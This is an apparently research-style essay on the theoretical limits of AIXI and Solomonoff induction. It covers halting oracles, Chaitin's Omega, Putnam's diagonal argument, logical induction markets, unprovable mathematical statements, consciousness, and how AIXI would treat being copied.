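### A box with a time limit

The universal prior contains a better explanation of the box's answers than pure chance. An ordinary computable device could run each program for $T$ steps, then output "yes" if the program has stopped and "no" if it hasn't. $T$ can be enormous and still have a short description, such as a tower of a hundred tens, each the exponent of the one below. If nobody can run a test for that long, nobody will catch the device giving a wrong "no".

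Suppose the aliens' box outputs "yes" for a program that halts only after more than $T$ steps. The impostor with limit $T$ would have output "no", so AIXI discards it and shifts its weight to impostors with higher limits. One of them always fits, because in any finite list of programs, each one that halts does so after a finite number of steps, and an impostor whose limit is above the largest of those numbers gives exactly the oracle's answers.

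AIXI would therefore learn to expect correct answers, at least to questions people are likely to ask, and would presumably buy a box if the answers helped it collect reward. Dai's fraud-prevention AI behaves less sensibly than it should, given its own prior. But AIXI never gives any weight to the hypothesis that the box has no time limit.

### What a million answers cost

Log loss, the score used in the dominance bound, measures this gap. If all programs are numbered in a fixed computable order and the box answers for each of the first $n$ in turn, someone who gives even odds every time loses $n$ bits. The universal predictor loses at most the length of the shortest program that prints the answers. That program can be much shorter than the list of answers, because a small hint is enough to work them out, although no program can do so unaided.

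Suppose that exactly five of eight programs halt. Anyone who knows this number can find out which five by running one step of each program in turn until five have stopped. The other three will never halt.

At most $n$ of the first $n$ programs halt, so writing down the number that do takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. A million programs fit within the first $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. The count for that list takes 21 bits, and about ten more specify the exponent 20. The universal predictor's total loss on a million answers is therefore at most about 30 bits, plus the fixed length of a program that does the running and counting. A predictor that gave even odds on every answer would lose a million bits. The count serves the same purpose as the impostor's time limit, because it determines the moment when the last of the halting programs stops.

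This is the easy half of a lemma that Jānis Barzdiņš proved in 1968. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states the lemma for every set whose members a program can list one by one, such as the set of programs that halt. Given $n$, the first $n$ answers about membership compress to $\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant. A compressed file that must also record $n$ can need twice as many bits, and Kummer (1994) proved in *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* that for some sets no method does better. A predictor doesn't need the extra bits, because it doesn't need to know where the sequence of answers ends.

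The running and counting may take longer than any computable function of $n$ allows. In the hard half of the lemma, Barzdiņš showed that for some of these sets, any computable limit on the running time raises the length of the description to at least a fixed fraction of $n$, with the fraction depending on the limit. So AIXI's loss stays at 30 bits because its computing power is unlimited. A time-limited program such as AIXI*tl*, or a human being, may lose an amount that grows in proportion to the number of answers.

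### Chaitin's Omega

The million answers took few bits to encode because they concerned short programs, of about 20 bits each. A questioner who chooses longer programs can make every answer take more bits to encode.

Gregory Chaitin defined a number, $\Omega$, that makes this precise. It is the probability that random bits fed to the reference machine spell out a program that halts:

$$\Omega=\sum_{q\ \text{halts}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

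A program can approach $\Omega$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ whenever a program $q$ stops, but it can't tell how much weight is still to come. Anyone with the aliens' box could find the binary digits of $\Omega$ with one question per digit. For the first digit, they would write a program that adds up the weights in this way and stops as soon as the total exceeds 1/2, then ask the box whether that program stops. If the box outputs "yes", $\Omega$ is more than 1/2 and its first digit is 1. The next question compares $\Omega$ with 3/4 or 1/4, depending on the first answer, and so on.

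The digits of $\Omega$ don't compress. If we had the first $n$ of them, we could add up the weights of programs as they halt until the total reached the number those digits represent. The remainder of $\Omega$ would then be less than $2^{-n}$. A program of $n$ bits or fewer would add at least $2^{-n}$, so any such program still running will never halt. We could then collect the outputs of the programs that halted and choose a string that isn't among them, which no program of $n$ bits or fewer can print. This fixed procedure computes the string from $n$ digits of $\Omega$, so those digits can't have a description much shorter than $n$ bits, or the string would have one too.

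A universal predictor predicting these digits in order does no better than chance, apart from a total advantage that never exceeds some constant. Over a thousand digits it loses about a thousand bits. This agrees with the earlier calculation, because the thousandth question concerns a program at least about a thousand bits long, which is somewhere around position $2^{1000}$ in the list, and $\log_2 2^{1000}$ is 1,000. The length of the longest program anyone asks about limits the total loss, however many questions they ask.

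No computable person does better here either. If one did, the universal predictor would catch up with her by dominance, and it doesn't.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam argued in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, that any fixed method of prediction has a similar gap, which suggests that the fault does not lie only in Solomonoff's choice of too narrow a class of worlds. Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam set two conditions on such a definition. It should eventually detect any computable pattern, since working scientists would, and it should be computable itself, or nobody could use it.

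No method meets both. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we calculate the probability the predictor gives to 1, then write 0 if that probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the right symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit at every step, while a short program that contains a copy of the predictor gets every symbol right.

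Solomonoff's predictor meets the first condition but not the second. It learns every computable sequence, and the sequence that would make its predictions fail is not computable.

Putnam believed that scientists escape the problem. They take hypotheses in the order people propose them and rely on the first that the data haven't refuted. If the true pattern is computable and somebody proposes it, they will settle on it. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, replies that this leaves all the difficulty in supplying the hypotheses. No computable procedure can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a scientific method that includes its own source of hypotheses must either be uncomputable or miss some pattern. Putnam treated human inventiveness as an outside oracle, and Sterkenburg repeats an objection by Kevin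 Kelly and colleagues, who asked why Carnap's methods should not have one too.

The same objection applies to Dai's contrast between people and maximisers. If a person learns by some fixed computable procedure, however messy, then there is a computable sequence that the person will never learn to predict. Unlike AIXI, people do move from one formal prior to a wider one when they see an argument like Putnam's, but nobody has shown that they could keep doing so without limit.

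### Going up a level

The obvious repair, a prior over machines that have halting oracles, gives the aliens' box some weight. But these machines cannot solve their own halting problem, and the new prior gives zero weight to a box that solves it. Dai made this point in the 2005 post. Logicians arrange such problems in the arithmetical hierarchy, where each level corresponds to computers with an oracle for the halting problem of the level below.

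Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, examines the consequences of the repair. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin had avoided Putnam's trap by widening the class from distributions that a program can compute to those that a program can approximate from below. The wider class has members that dominate all the others. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and a program can't approximate that ratio from below. It can only produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, without any sign of when they have settled. Logicians call such a value limit computable. If we admit all limit-computable predictors as rivals, Putnam's construction works again with a halting oracle, and Sterkenburg notes that his two proofs carry over to every level of the hierarchy.

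AIXI is higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than the predictor inside it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that by default AIXI isn't limit computable. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, it lies at or below the third level of the hierarchy, counting ordinary programs as the first. If AIXI may choose any action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, it drops to the second level, that of the limit-computable problems, which are those an ordinary computer could solve with a halting oracle. Part of the difference comes from ties, because ever better estimates may keep changing which of two actions with almost equal values is ahead.

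So even an AIXI allowed to make small mistakes would need something like the aliens' box to run, yet its prior gives no weight to a world that contains one. Having the box in its own machinery wouldn't help it predict $\Omega$, because it would use the box to calculate the exact weights of computable environments, and no computable environment predicts $\Omega$'s digits.

### Worlds that no definition reaches

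In 2005 Dai also considered abandoning the hierarchy and measuring a world's simplicity by its shortest definition in the language of set theory instead of its shortest program. Most of mathematics can be written in that language. Halting oracles at every level of the hierarchy have short definitions in it, so they would all get a reasonably large weight.

This fails because, as Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s, no sufficiently rich formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, one could use the definition to construct a sentence $L$ equivalent to "$L$ is not true". $L$ would then be true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction. If aliens had a box that decided the truth of every sentence of set theory, a definition of the box's behaviour would be a definition of truth. The language therefore has no such definition, and the new prior gives the box zero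 weight. Dai wrote that people would think such a box very unlikely, but not completely impossible.

*Open Problems* applies the argument to a version of Solomonoff induction based on second-order logic, which can make statements about all properties of things as well as about the things themselves. A commenter objected that an agent would be right to rule out the truth box. If the box is part of the universe it answers questions about, one can ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question. Dai replied that the box decides sentences of some logic, and that the universe containing it may be richer than anything the logic can describe. Dai wanted a method that gives some weight to a truth box for any formal language, but the commenter pointed out that this may be impossible, because no language in a specified set can define truth for all the languages in that set. Dai accepted that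 the problem extends beyond Solomonoff induction, and said he would settle for a principled reason to give such boxes zero weight.

A second argument in *Open Problems* does not depend on a particular logic. It is based on Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twelve words", a phrase that seems to name that number in eleven. For any prior $P$, "the first object, in alphabetical order, to which $P$ gives less than some extremely small probability" is a short description of that object. A prior that favours simple things should therefore have given the object a higher probability.

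Commenters found two weak points. The description has to include a description of $P$, which may be long. The object may also be uncomputable, in which case the phrase isn't a description under Solomonoff's theory. Dai answered the second point by asking how anybody could be sure that physics doesn't allow a machine that finds the object and gives it to us. The disagreement seems to depend on this question, because someone who is certain that physics is computable has no reason to want a wider prior. Sterkenburg calls this stance hard to evaluate and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's 1985 remark that nature, as far as he knew, doesn't share the computational limits of statisticians.

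The argument still doesn't identify a better prior for someone who is less than certain, because it applies to every prior. For any prior $P$, Putnam's method constructs a sequence on which $P$ loses at least one bit per symbol, and a language that can define $P$ can define that sequence in a few more words. One commenter observed that the universal predictor's predictions at least move towards even odds on the sequence built against it, and doubted that anyone could say what a solution would look like.

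### What the believer gains

The strongest defence of AIXI is that, even if all this is true, a person gains little by believing in the box. In *RE: is induction unformalizable?* (2005), a mailing-list member who signed as Ben replied to Dai that such paradoxes never arise in the experience of any finite system. A commenter under *Open Problems* made a similar argument more precisely. Suppose we ask the aliens' box whether certain programs halt, and then run them. A believer predicts that the programs marked "no" will keep running and gives each of the others a small chance of stopping at every step. That strategy is computable, since it takes the box's outputs as given. By the dominance bound, the universal predictor therefore loses at most a constant more than the believer, and the constant is small because the strategy only has to copy the box's answers.

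This reply seems to succeed for prediction. It treats AIXI's hypothesis class as a list of rival forecasters, which includes every computable one, rather than as a list of possible worlds, which leaves some out. Sterkenburg distinguishes a predictor that is reliable in every world from one that does as well as any rival. He compares the second aim with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which holds that induction will succeed if any method can.

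The defence covers AIXI but not any imitation we could build. A program that approximates AIXI is computable, so Putnam's construction applies to it, and someone who has read its source code can perfectly predict a sequence that it never learns. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses this against two common replies to critics: that computers can approximate the uncomputable universal prior, and that the choice of prior matters little because predictions converge. A computable approximation can't have the full guarantee of convergence.

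The believer and everything she uses must also be computable. If she has a box that answers the halting problem and AIXI can't see its outputs, she can predict the digits of $\Omega$ with certainty while AIXI loses about a bit on each, and the gap grows without limit. The same would be true if brains relied on an uncomputable process, though no evidence in these debates suggests that they do.

The dominance bound doesn't cover bets about the indefinite future either. The commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* who wondered whether a losing maximiser really wanted money had in mind bets on the busy beaver numbers. BB($n$) is the largest number of steps taken by any $n$-state machine that eventually stops, and it grows faster than any computable function. Suppose a sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on. During a very long row of ones, the universal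 predictor comes to favour the simple hypothesis that only ones will follow. A mathematician who recognises the pattern bets that another zero will come, and wins. She can't use this knowledge to forecast the next symbol well, because she can't compute when the zero is due, so the bound doesn't protect AIXI from losing the bet. But AIXI would have to live a very long time to lose it. Some six-state machines run for more steps than ordinary notation can express, and a finite horizon or a discount makes rewards that far away almost worthless.

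AIXI's utility is its reward, so a box that perfectly imitates a halting oracle is as good to it as a real one. An agent with the same prior could lose more than AIXI if its utility depended on what the box is. Its designers might, for example, have asked it to preserve a genuine halting oracle if one ever turned up. Because it gives zero probability to the box being genuine, it would trade away a real oracle for any gain, however small, even though its forecasts of everything it will ever observe could still be as good as AIXI's.

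## Whether a mathematical statement is true

Whether a program halts is a mathematical question, and the aliens' box was useful to AIXI only because its answers arrived as percepts. Other mathematical questions, including three famous ones, have less to do with anything AIXI could observe.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 + 7. Computers have checked every case up to about $4\times10^{18}$, but this doesn't prove the conjecture, because a larger number might be an exception.

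The second question is whether ZFC is consistent. ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is the standard list of axioms about sets, and nearly all of modern mathematics follows from it. It is consistent if no contradiction, such as 0 = 1, follows from it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so any proof that ZFC is consistent has to assume something that ZFC doesn't prove.

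The continuum hypothesis concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Georg Cantor proved that the points on a line can't be paired off with the whole numbers, so there are more points than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis states that no set has a size in between. Gödel later showed that ZFC can't refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC can't prove it either, provided that ZFC is consistent.

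### What a percept could show

A percept could refute Goldbach's conjecture by displaying an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, or refute the consistency of ZFC by displaying a derivation of 0 = 1. A program can check either display in finite time. A program can also search for one and stop if it finds it, so each question is whether a particular program halts.

Adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC produces no new theorems about whole numbers, and therefore none about what any program will print. AIXI's environments are programs, so no percept could count for or against the hypothesis.

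Suppose a computer in AIXI's world tests one even number per cycle and turns on a lamp if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. One program in AIXI's mixture runs exactly this search. If the billionth number tested is an exception, this program turns on the lamp in cycle one billion, and AIXI's equation accounts for that from the beginning because it is defined using each program's actual output. AIXI may still be unsure whether the lamp will come on, since in other programs the lamp runs on a timer. But this uncertainty is entirely about which program is the real world, not about arithmetic.

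AIXI assigns weights to programs, which give it probabilities for percepts but not for Goldbach's conjecture. Adding up the weights of all the environments in which the conjecture is true would give either all of the weight or none of it, because arithmetic is the same in every environment. AIXI's equation does not calculate this total.

The conjecture can still affect what AIXI does. Some programs search for an exception to it and print their first percept only after finding one. Such a program adds its weight to AIXI's sums if the conjecture is false and adds nothing if it is true. A similar program could search for a contradiction in ZFC. So AIXI's exact weights depend on whether the conjecture is true and whether ZFC is consistent, but AIXI has no step that works out either answer from them. The weights don't depend on the continuum hypothesis.

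*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why we can't get reliable probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic by numbering them and showing AIXI their truth values as percepts. No program can print a verdict on every sentence without eventually contradicting Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. So as the list of axioms grows, the universal prior's probability that all of them hold shrinks to zero, and probabilities conditional on them may not be well behaved.

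### Paying for an answer

AIXI will still give an answer if somebody rewards it for one. Suppose it must print "true" or "false" when asked about the continuum hypothesis, and a panel of mathematicians gives it a reward of 1 if the panel approves of the answer and 0 otherwise. Based on its past observations of the panel, AIXI assigns probability 0.7 to approval of "true" and 0.3 to approval of "false". These are also the expected rewards, so it prints "true".

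This shows which answer AIXI expects the panel to prefer. If we replaced the panel with one of the opposite opinion, AIXI would print "false", although the mathematics would be the same. If the rules also allowed "ZFC does not settle this", and AIXI expected approval for that with probability 0.95, it would print that instead. The 0.7 is also not the probability that the hypothesis is true. The approval probabilities for "true" and "false" happen to add up to 1 here, but for a panel that liked any well-argued answer they might be 0.9 and 0.8.

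We can learn something about mathematics from the output if the panel's approval depends on the mathematics. Suppose the question is Goldbach's conjecture, and the panel rewards only a proof that passes a mechanical check. Once AIXI has learned how the check works, it will print a valid proof if one is short enough to finish before its horizon, and we can check the proof ourselves.

Even a panel that goes by its own judgement may be informative. Suppose that such panels have been right nine times in ten, both when they ruled a conjecture true and when they ruled it false. If this panel has a 0.7 chance of ruling Goldbach's conjecture true and a 0.3 chance of ruling it false, then the conjecture is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% likely to be true. We can't do this for the continuum hypothesis, because nobody has a record comparing panels' rulings on such questions with the correct answers.

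### Being unsure of a calculation

People are often unsure whether a mathematical statement is true because they haven't finished the calculation. This kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, never arises for AIXI, and ordinary probability theory cannot represent it.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from everything, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. So a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2 if it is true, and must give it a probability of 0 if it is false. These laws are correct for a reasoner who can finish any calculation at once, but they don't help someone who has to bet on the digit in the next minute, for whom a probability of 10% seems about right. I. J. Good noticed this problem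 in 1950.

Mathematicians can become more confident in a conjecture before anyone proves it. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. But they couldn't use Bayes's rule to work out how much to raise it, because the rule assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. AIXI's definition makes the same assumption, so it doesn't specify how a finite reasoner should make such a change.

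### Probabilities for sentences

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) ask what probability a sentence should have, given the probabilities of some others. They want a prior that agrees with deductive logic and can learn general laws, such as "all ravens are black", from instances.

A prior can do this only if it treats a general law as the limit of its instances. Haim Gaifman stated this condition in 1964. If $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ are names for all the objects in question, then

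$$\mu(\forall x\,\varphi(x))=\lim_{n\to\infty}\mu(\varphi(t_1)\wedge\cdots\wedge\varphi(t_n))$$

The left side is the probability that $\varphi$ holds for everything, and the right side is the limit of the probability that it holds for the first $n$ named objects.

Suppose the prior probability that all ravens are black is 0.1. After we observe $n$ ravens, all of them black, Bayes's rule gives this hypothesis a posterior probability of 0.1 divided by the prior probability that the first $n$ ravens are all black. Under the Gaifman condition, this divisor falls towards 0.1 as $n$ grows, so the posterior rises towards 1. If the divisor fell only to 0.2, the posterior would never exceed 0.5, even if every raven with a name turned out to be black.

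The law also needs a prior probability above 0. Suppose each raven has an independent 1/2 chance of being black. However many black ravens the agent sees, it gives the next one a probability of 1/2 and remains certain that a non-black raven exists. Hutter and colleagues rule this out with a second condition, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot. Roughly, it requires a positive probability for any sentence that could be true in a world where everything relevant has a name. They prove that some priors satisfy both conditions, and that an agent can become nearly certain of any such law after enough instances exactly when its prior does so.

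An agent whose prior satisfies the Gaifman condition and respects the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of Goldbach's conjecture from the start if the conjecture is true. A finite calculation settles whether 100 is the sum of two primes, so the prior gives the right answer probability 1. If the conjecture is true, every finite group of its instances has probability 1 for the same reason, and by the Gaifman condition so does the conjecture. The same argument applies to the consistency of ZFC. So the theory describes how a finite reasoner can learn about ravens, but not how it should treat a conjecture it hasn't yet proved.

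No program can follow the theory exactly, which is why Hutter and colleagues call their example of an agent "fictitious". According to *Logical Induction*, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can even approximate Hutter and colleagues' prior. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that when the objects are the ordinary whole numbers, such priors lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and so above AIXI. In that case a sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 exactly when it is true, so a formula of arithmetic that defined the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem forbids.

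Mercier and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that sentences can only be about the ordinary whole numbers. That assumption alone implies the Gaifman condition. If they instead base the probabilities on what is provable, a formula can define some of the resulting priors, but a program still can't compute any of them.

### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the Gaifman condition so that a program could compute a reasoner's probabilities. They imagine a stock market in which every mathematical sentence has a share, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 0.7.

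Each day a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders respond with orders, using strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. We value a trader's shares under every way of marking sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its losses under these valuations are bounded but its gains are unbounded.

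For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. By the time the theorem appears, the trader has risked a limited sum, and it gains 50 cents every day after that. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this criterion. Their rules require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so somewhere between a price at which a trader would buy and one at which it would sell, it does neither. The program combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader would neither buy nor sell.

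This criterion guarantees that the price of every sentence converges and that the final prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and refuted sentences at 0. Prices can also rise before a proof is found. If a program can quickly write down an endless series of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however hard the theorems are to prove. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these shares at a discount and profit whenever a proof arrived. If no fast method predicts certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents until someone can calculate the digit.

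These guarantees are about the long run, so the sequence would still meet the criterion if someone set every price to zero on day 23. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", and it doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. It suggests that a program could use such prices to judge whether another program will cooperate with it, before finding a proof either way.

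Suppose such a market has to price the three test questions, and the published theorems are those of Peano arithmetic. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, each of its instances is a theorem, and the market comes to price them near $1. The conjecture itself reaches $1 only if Peano arithmetic proves it. If it is true but unprovable, its price settles below $1, even though every instance ends at $1. Peano arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent unless ZFC is inconsistent, so the price of that claim also stays below $1 if the claim is true. Pricing a general claim below $1 when all its instances end at $1 violates the Gaifman condition, but no computable method with coherent final prices could satisfy that condition.

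If the published theorems are those of ZFC, and ZFC is consistent, the price of the continuum hypothesis settles strictly between $0 and $1. A trader with $1 can buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time, without ever spending more than $1. ZFC never refutes the hypothesis, so there is always a valuation in which every share pays. If the price fell to 0, the trader's possible winnings would therefore grow without limit. A trader betting on the negation keeps the price from reaching $1 in the same way.

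Nobody will ever prove the hypothesis or its negation from ZFC. If shares paid only when a proof appeared, shares in either would be worthless, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this a market in provability. Logical induction values a trader's shares without waiting for a proof. If a share in the hypothesis cost 20 cents and one in its negation cost 30 cents, a trader could buy both for 50 cents, and in every valuation exactly one of them would be worth $1. The two prices must therefore approach a total of $1.

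### Who chooses the axioms?

The criterion doesn't determine the final price of the continuum hypothesis. Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that this price is at least a certain distance from $0 and $1, and their bound weakens as the shortest program that prints the sentence gets longer.

The market also doesn't determine which axioms to use. Conditioning all its prices on the continuum hypothesis gives a logical inductor for ZFC plus the hypothesis, and conditioning them on the negation gives one for ZFC plus the negation. Both inductors have every guarantee described above. In the theory of Hutter and colleagues, axioms are sentences that somebody has given probability 1.

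Starting without any axioms about sets doesn't avoid the choice. If the axioms of ZFC are consistent, the market would then leave a positive probability that they are all true together. But it would do the same for any other consistent list of axioms that a program can print, and pure logic would never refute any of these lists.

Garrabrant and colleagues found their criterion through reasoning that the market doesn't do. They collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, including the Gaifman condition, and proved that their algorithm has 12 of them. *My take on agent foundations*, a post on LessWrong, compares such work to science, with intuitions as the data and the criterion as a hypothesis that fits most of them. A commenter replied that even complete solutions to problems such as logical uncertainty wouldn't produce an AI that was "philosophically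 or metaphilosophically competent". That seems right about the market, because its prices can change as theorems appear but the criterion it has to meet stays the same.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai contrasts mathematics, where a proof can settle any debate, with philosophy, where perhaps no fixed number of arguments is enough. The continuum hypothesis lies on the boundary between the two. Gödel and Cohen showed that ZFC, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it, but whether to accept a further axiom is a question for the philosophy of mathematics.

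Formalists hold that mathematics consists of working out what follows from chosen axioms. On this view, the continuum hypothesis holds in some systems and fails in others, and there is nothing else to know, so AIXI isn't missing any fact about it. This defence doesn't extend to the consistency of ZFC. Most formalists would accept that there is a definite answer to whether some finite string of symbols is a valid derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms of ZFC, and AIXI has no belief about that either.

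Realists about sets hold that sets exist whether or not anyone writes down axioms for them, and that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false of them. If they are right, there is a fact that AIXI can't represent. Gödel, a realist, expected mathematicians to find new axioms that would settle the question. He thought they might judge an axiom partly by its consequences, much as physicists judge a theory. Some proposed axioms settle the continuum hypothesis and also have consequences for whole numbers, which a calculation could in principle refute. AIXI could learn to predict the results of such calculations. But if two axioms had the same consequences for whole numbers and disagreed about the continuum hypothesis, no percept would favour either. A realist would then have to judge by which one seemed true of sets. Formalists deny that anyone can discover a fact this way, and nothing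 in AIXI's equation corresponds to such a judgement.

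## Whether a system is conscious

A system is conscious if it has experiences, such as feeling a burn or seeing red. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia. Everybody seems to know that they themselves are conscious. People who burn a hand know that it hurts without looking for the hypothesis that best predicts their own behaviour. This makes it harder to defend AIXI's lack of a view on consciousness by saying that there is no fact to miss, as a formalist can for the continuum hypothesis.

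### Porter's argument

In the LessWrong post *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* (2012), Mitchell Porter argued that an AI that learns only by fitting models to data could never discover what pain is. He addressed the post to the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that hoped to build an AI with goals that are good for people. Such an AI would need a correct model of the world, and Porter doubted that it could get one by computation alone.

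The models he had in mind are state machines, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. A turnstile is a simple example. In state A, a push does nothing, and a coin moves it to state B. In state B, a push lets one person through and returns it to state A. An AI could learn these rules by watching, without knowing the words "locked" and "unlocked". It would miss nothing, because "locked" only describes what happens when someone pushes.

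Suppose the AI then watches people touch hot stoves. It learns that heat on the skin causes some state Y in the brain, and that Y causes people to pull their hands away and shout. This model may be correct in every detail, but Porter objects that it leaves out that Y hurts. Finding the smallest state machine that fits the data shows Y's causes and effects, but it "cannot by itself tell you what those states are 'like'". A human would have to tell the AI that Y is pain.

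Porter worried that the AI's programmers would build in a false theory about which states are felt. The AI could replace a false theory of physics when its predictions turned out wrong, but a false theory of consciousness might predict everything correctly, and then the AI would never have grounds to drop it.

None of this requires the brain to do anything uncomputable. Porter accepts that a computer could simulate the causal process that qualia are part of. Brains can therefore belong to AIXI's hypothesis class, unlike the aliens' halting oracle, and AIXI could learn to predict everything people do, including what they say about their experiences.

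Porter also suggested, more speculatively, that a conscious mind is a single physical object, perhaps a mass of entangled electrons in the brain, and that a computer simulation of this object would not be conscious. He admitted that this might be wrong, but pointed out that his argument against defining consciousness by physics or computation doesn't depend on it.

### Worlds that look the same

AIXI defines an environment as a rule for the probabilities of percepts, which gives Porter's argument a formal version. If two worlds give every percept the same probability whatever the agent does, they are the same environment. Suppose the people AIXI meets have experiences in one world, but in another they behave in exactly the same way and feel nothing. A mixture over environments has only one entry for these two worlds.

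AIXI's equation can also sum over programs, which allows finer distinctions. One program might simulate people neuron by neuron, while another prints the same percepts by looking up their behaviour in an enormous table it has calculated in advance. Under some theories of consciousness, the people in the first world would be conscious but those in the second would not. Suppose the simulating program is 100 bits long and the table program is 110 bits long. As with the earlier 3-bit and 5-bit programs, no percept can change their odds, which stay at $2^{10} = 1024$ to 1 in favour of the simulation. If these were the only two programs, AIXI would assign the simulation a probability of about 99.9%. On a reference machine where the lengths were swapped, it would assign that probability to the table.

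One can defend these odds by arguing that simplicity is a good reason to prefer a theory. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, recommends program length as an objective way to choose between physical theories that are so far "predictively indistinguishable", such as string theory and the standard model of particle physics combined with gravity. But program length can't help us choose between two worlds that run the same computation and differ only in whether anyone feels anything, because the same program describes both.

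The odds AIXI assigns to the two worlds don't affect its choices, because each action has the same expected reward in both. Finding out which world it is in therefore wouldn't increase its expected reward, even when its programs can represent the difference.

Hutter would probably not accept that AIXI is missing anything. In *Marcus Hutter*, an interview with Fridman, he said he saw no difference between compression, understanding and prediction. On that view, an agent that predicts people perfectly also understands them perfectly. Porter disagrees because he thinks people have a source of knowledge besides prediction. In his view, they know what pain is because they have felt it.

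Even if running its calculation felt like something, AIXI could not use that feeling. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* compares the world, as a predictor of this kind models it, to a "qualia factory" that produces the predictor's experiences. But the predictor receives only bits, so a red pixel arrives as a number. A feeling that accompanied the number would not appear in AIXI's equation, so it could not change AIXI's actions.

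People can't observe each other's feelings either. According to Porter, they assume that others who resemble them on the outside also resemble them on the inside. They are generalising from a single case, their own, but AIXI has no case to generalise from.

### Copying AIXI

The question of who has which experiences becomes practical if AIXI can be copied. Nobody can run AIXI itself, so imagine a physical machine that closely approximates it. Engineers offer to copy the machine's entire memory into a second machine overnight. In the morning, the original's camera will show a red room and the copy's will show a blue one. Before the copying, which room should the machine expect to see?

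AIXI's equation needs a probability for the next percept, and the engineers' plan doesn't provide one because both percepts will occur, one in each room. Even an exact prediction of what will happen to both machines could leave AIXI without a rule for deciding which stream of percepts to count as its own.

Each program in AIXI's mixture that simulates the laboratory must also specify which signal in it to print, and this works like an address. If the address refers to hardware, such as "the camera on machine 1", the program prints red. To print blue, it would have to switch to machine 2 on that particular night, which might take another 30 bits. The odds in favour of red would then be $2^{30}$ to 1, or about a billion to one. But the address could refer to memory, such as "the camera of a machine that remembers this history". In the morning two machines fit that description, and one more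 bit selects either of them, so red and blue are equally likely. Both kinds of address fit every percept up to that night, and the reference machine determines which kind is shorter.

The choice of address can decide whether AIXI accepts the offer. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.5 if it refuses, but if it accepts, the original gets 0.2 and the copy gets 1. Let $p$ be the probability that AIXI assigns to seeing the blue room. The expected reward for accepting is $0.2(1-p)+p = 0.2+0.8p$, which exceeds 0.5 if $p > 0.375$. AIXI refuses if hardware addresses dominate its prior and accepts if memory addresses do. It never adds the two machines' rewards together, because its equation contains only one stream of rewards.

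Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal the right value of $p$. Suppose the engineers copy every machine on each of ten nights, which makes 1,024 machines. One has seen only red rooms, another has seen only blue rooms, and 252 have seen each colour five times. The machine that saw only red will be confident of seeing red again, but if the engineers copy it once more, the new copy will see blue. Each machine has learned correctly from its own history. Averaged over all 1,024 machines, every method of prediction loses at least 10 bits over the ten mornings, and giving even odds every time loses exactly 10. A designer who cared equally about all the machines would therefore want even odds, but AIXI's equation doesn't include that concern.

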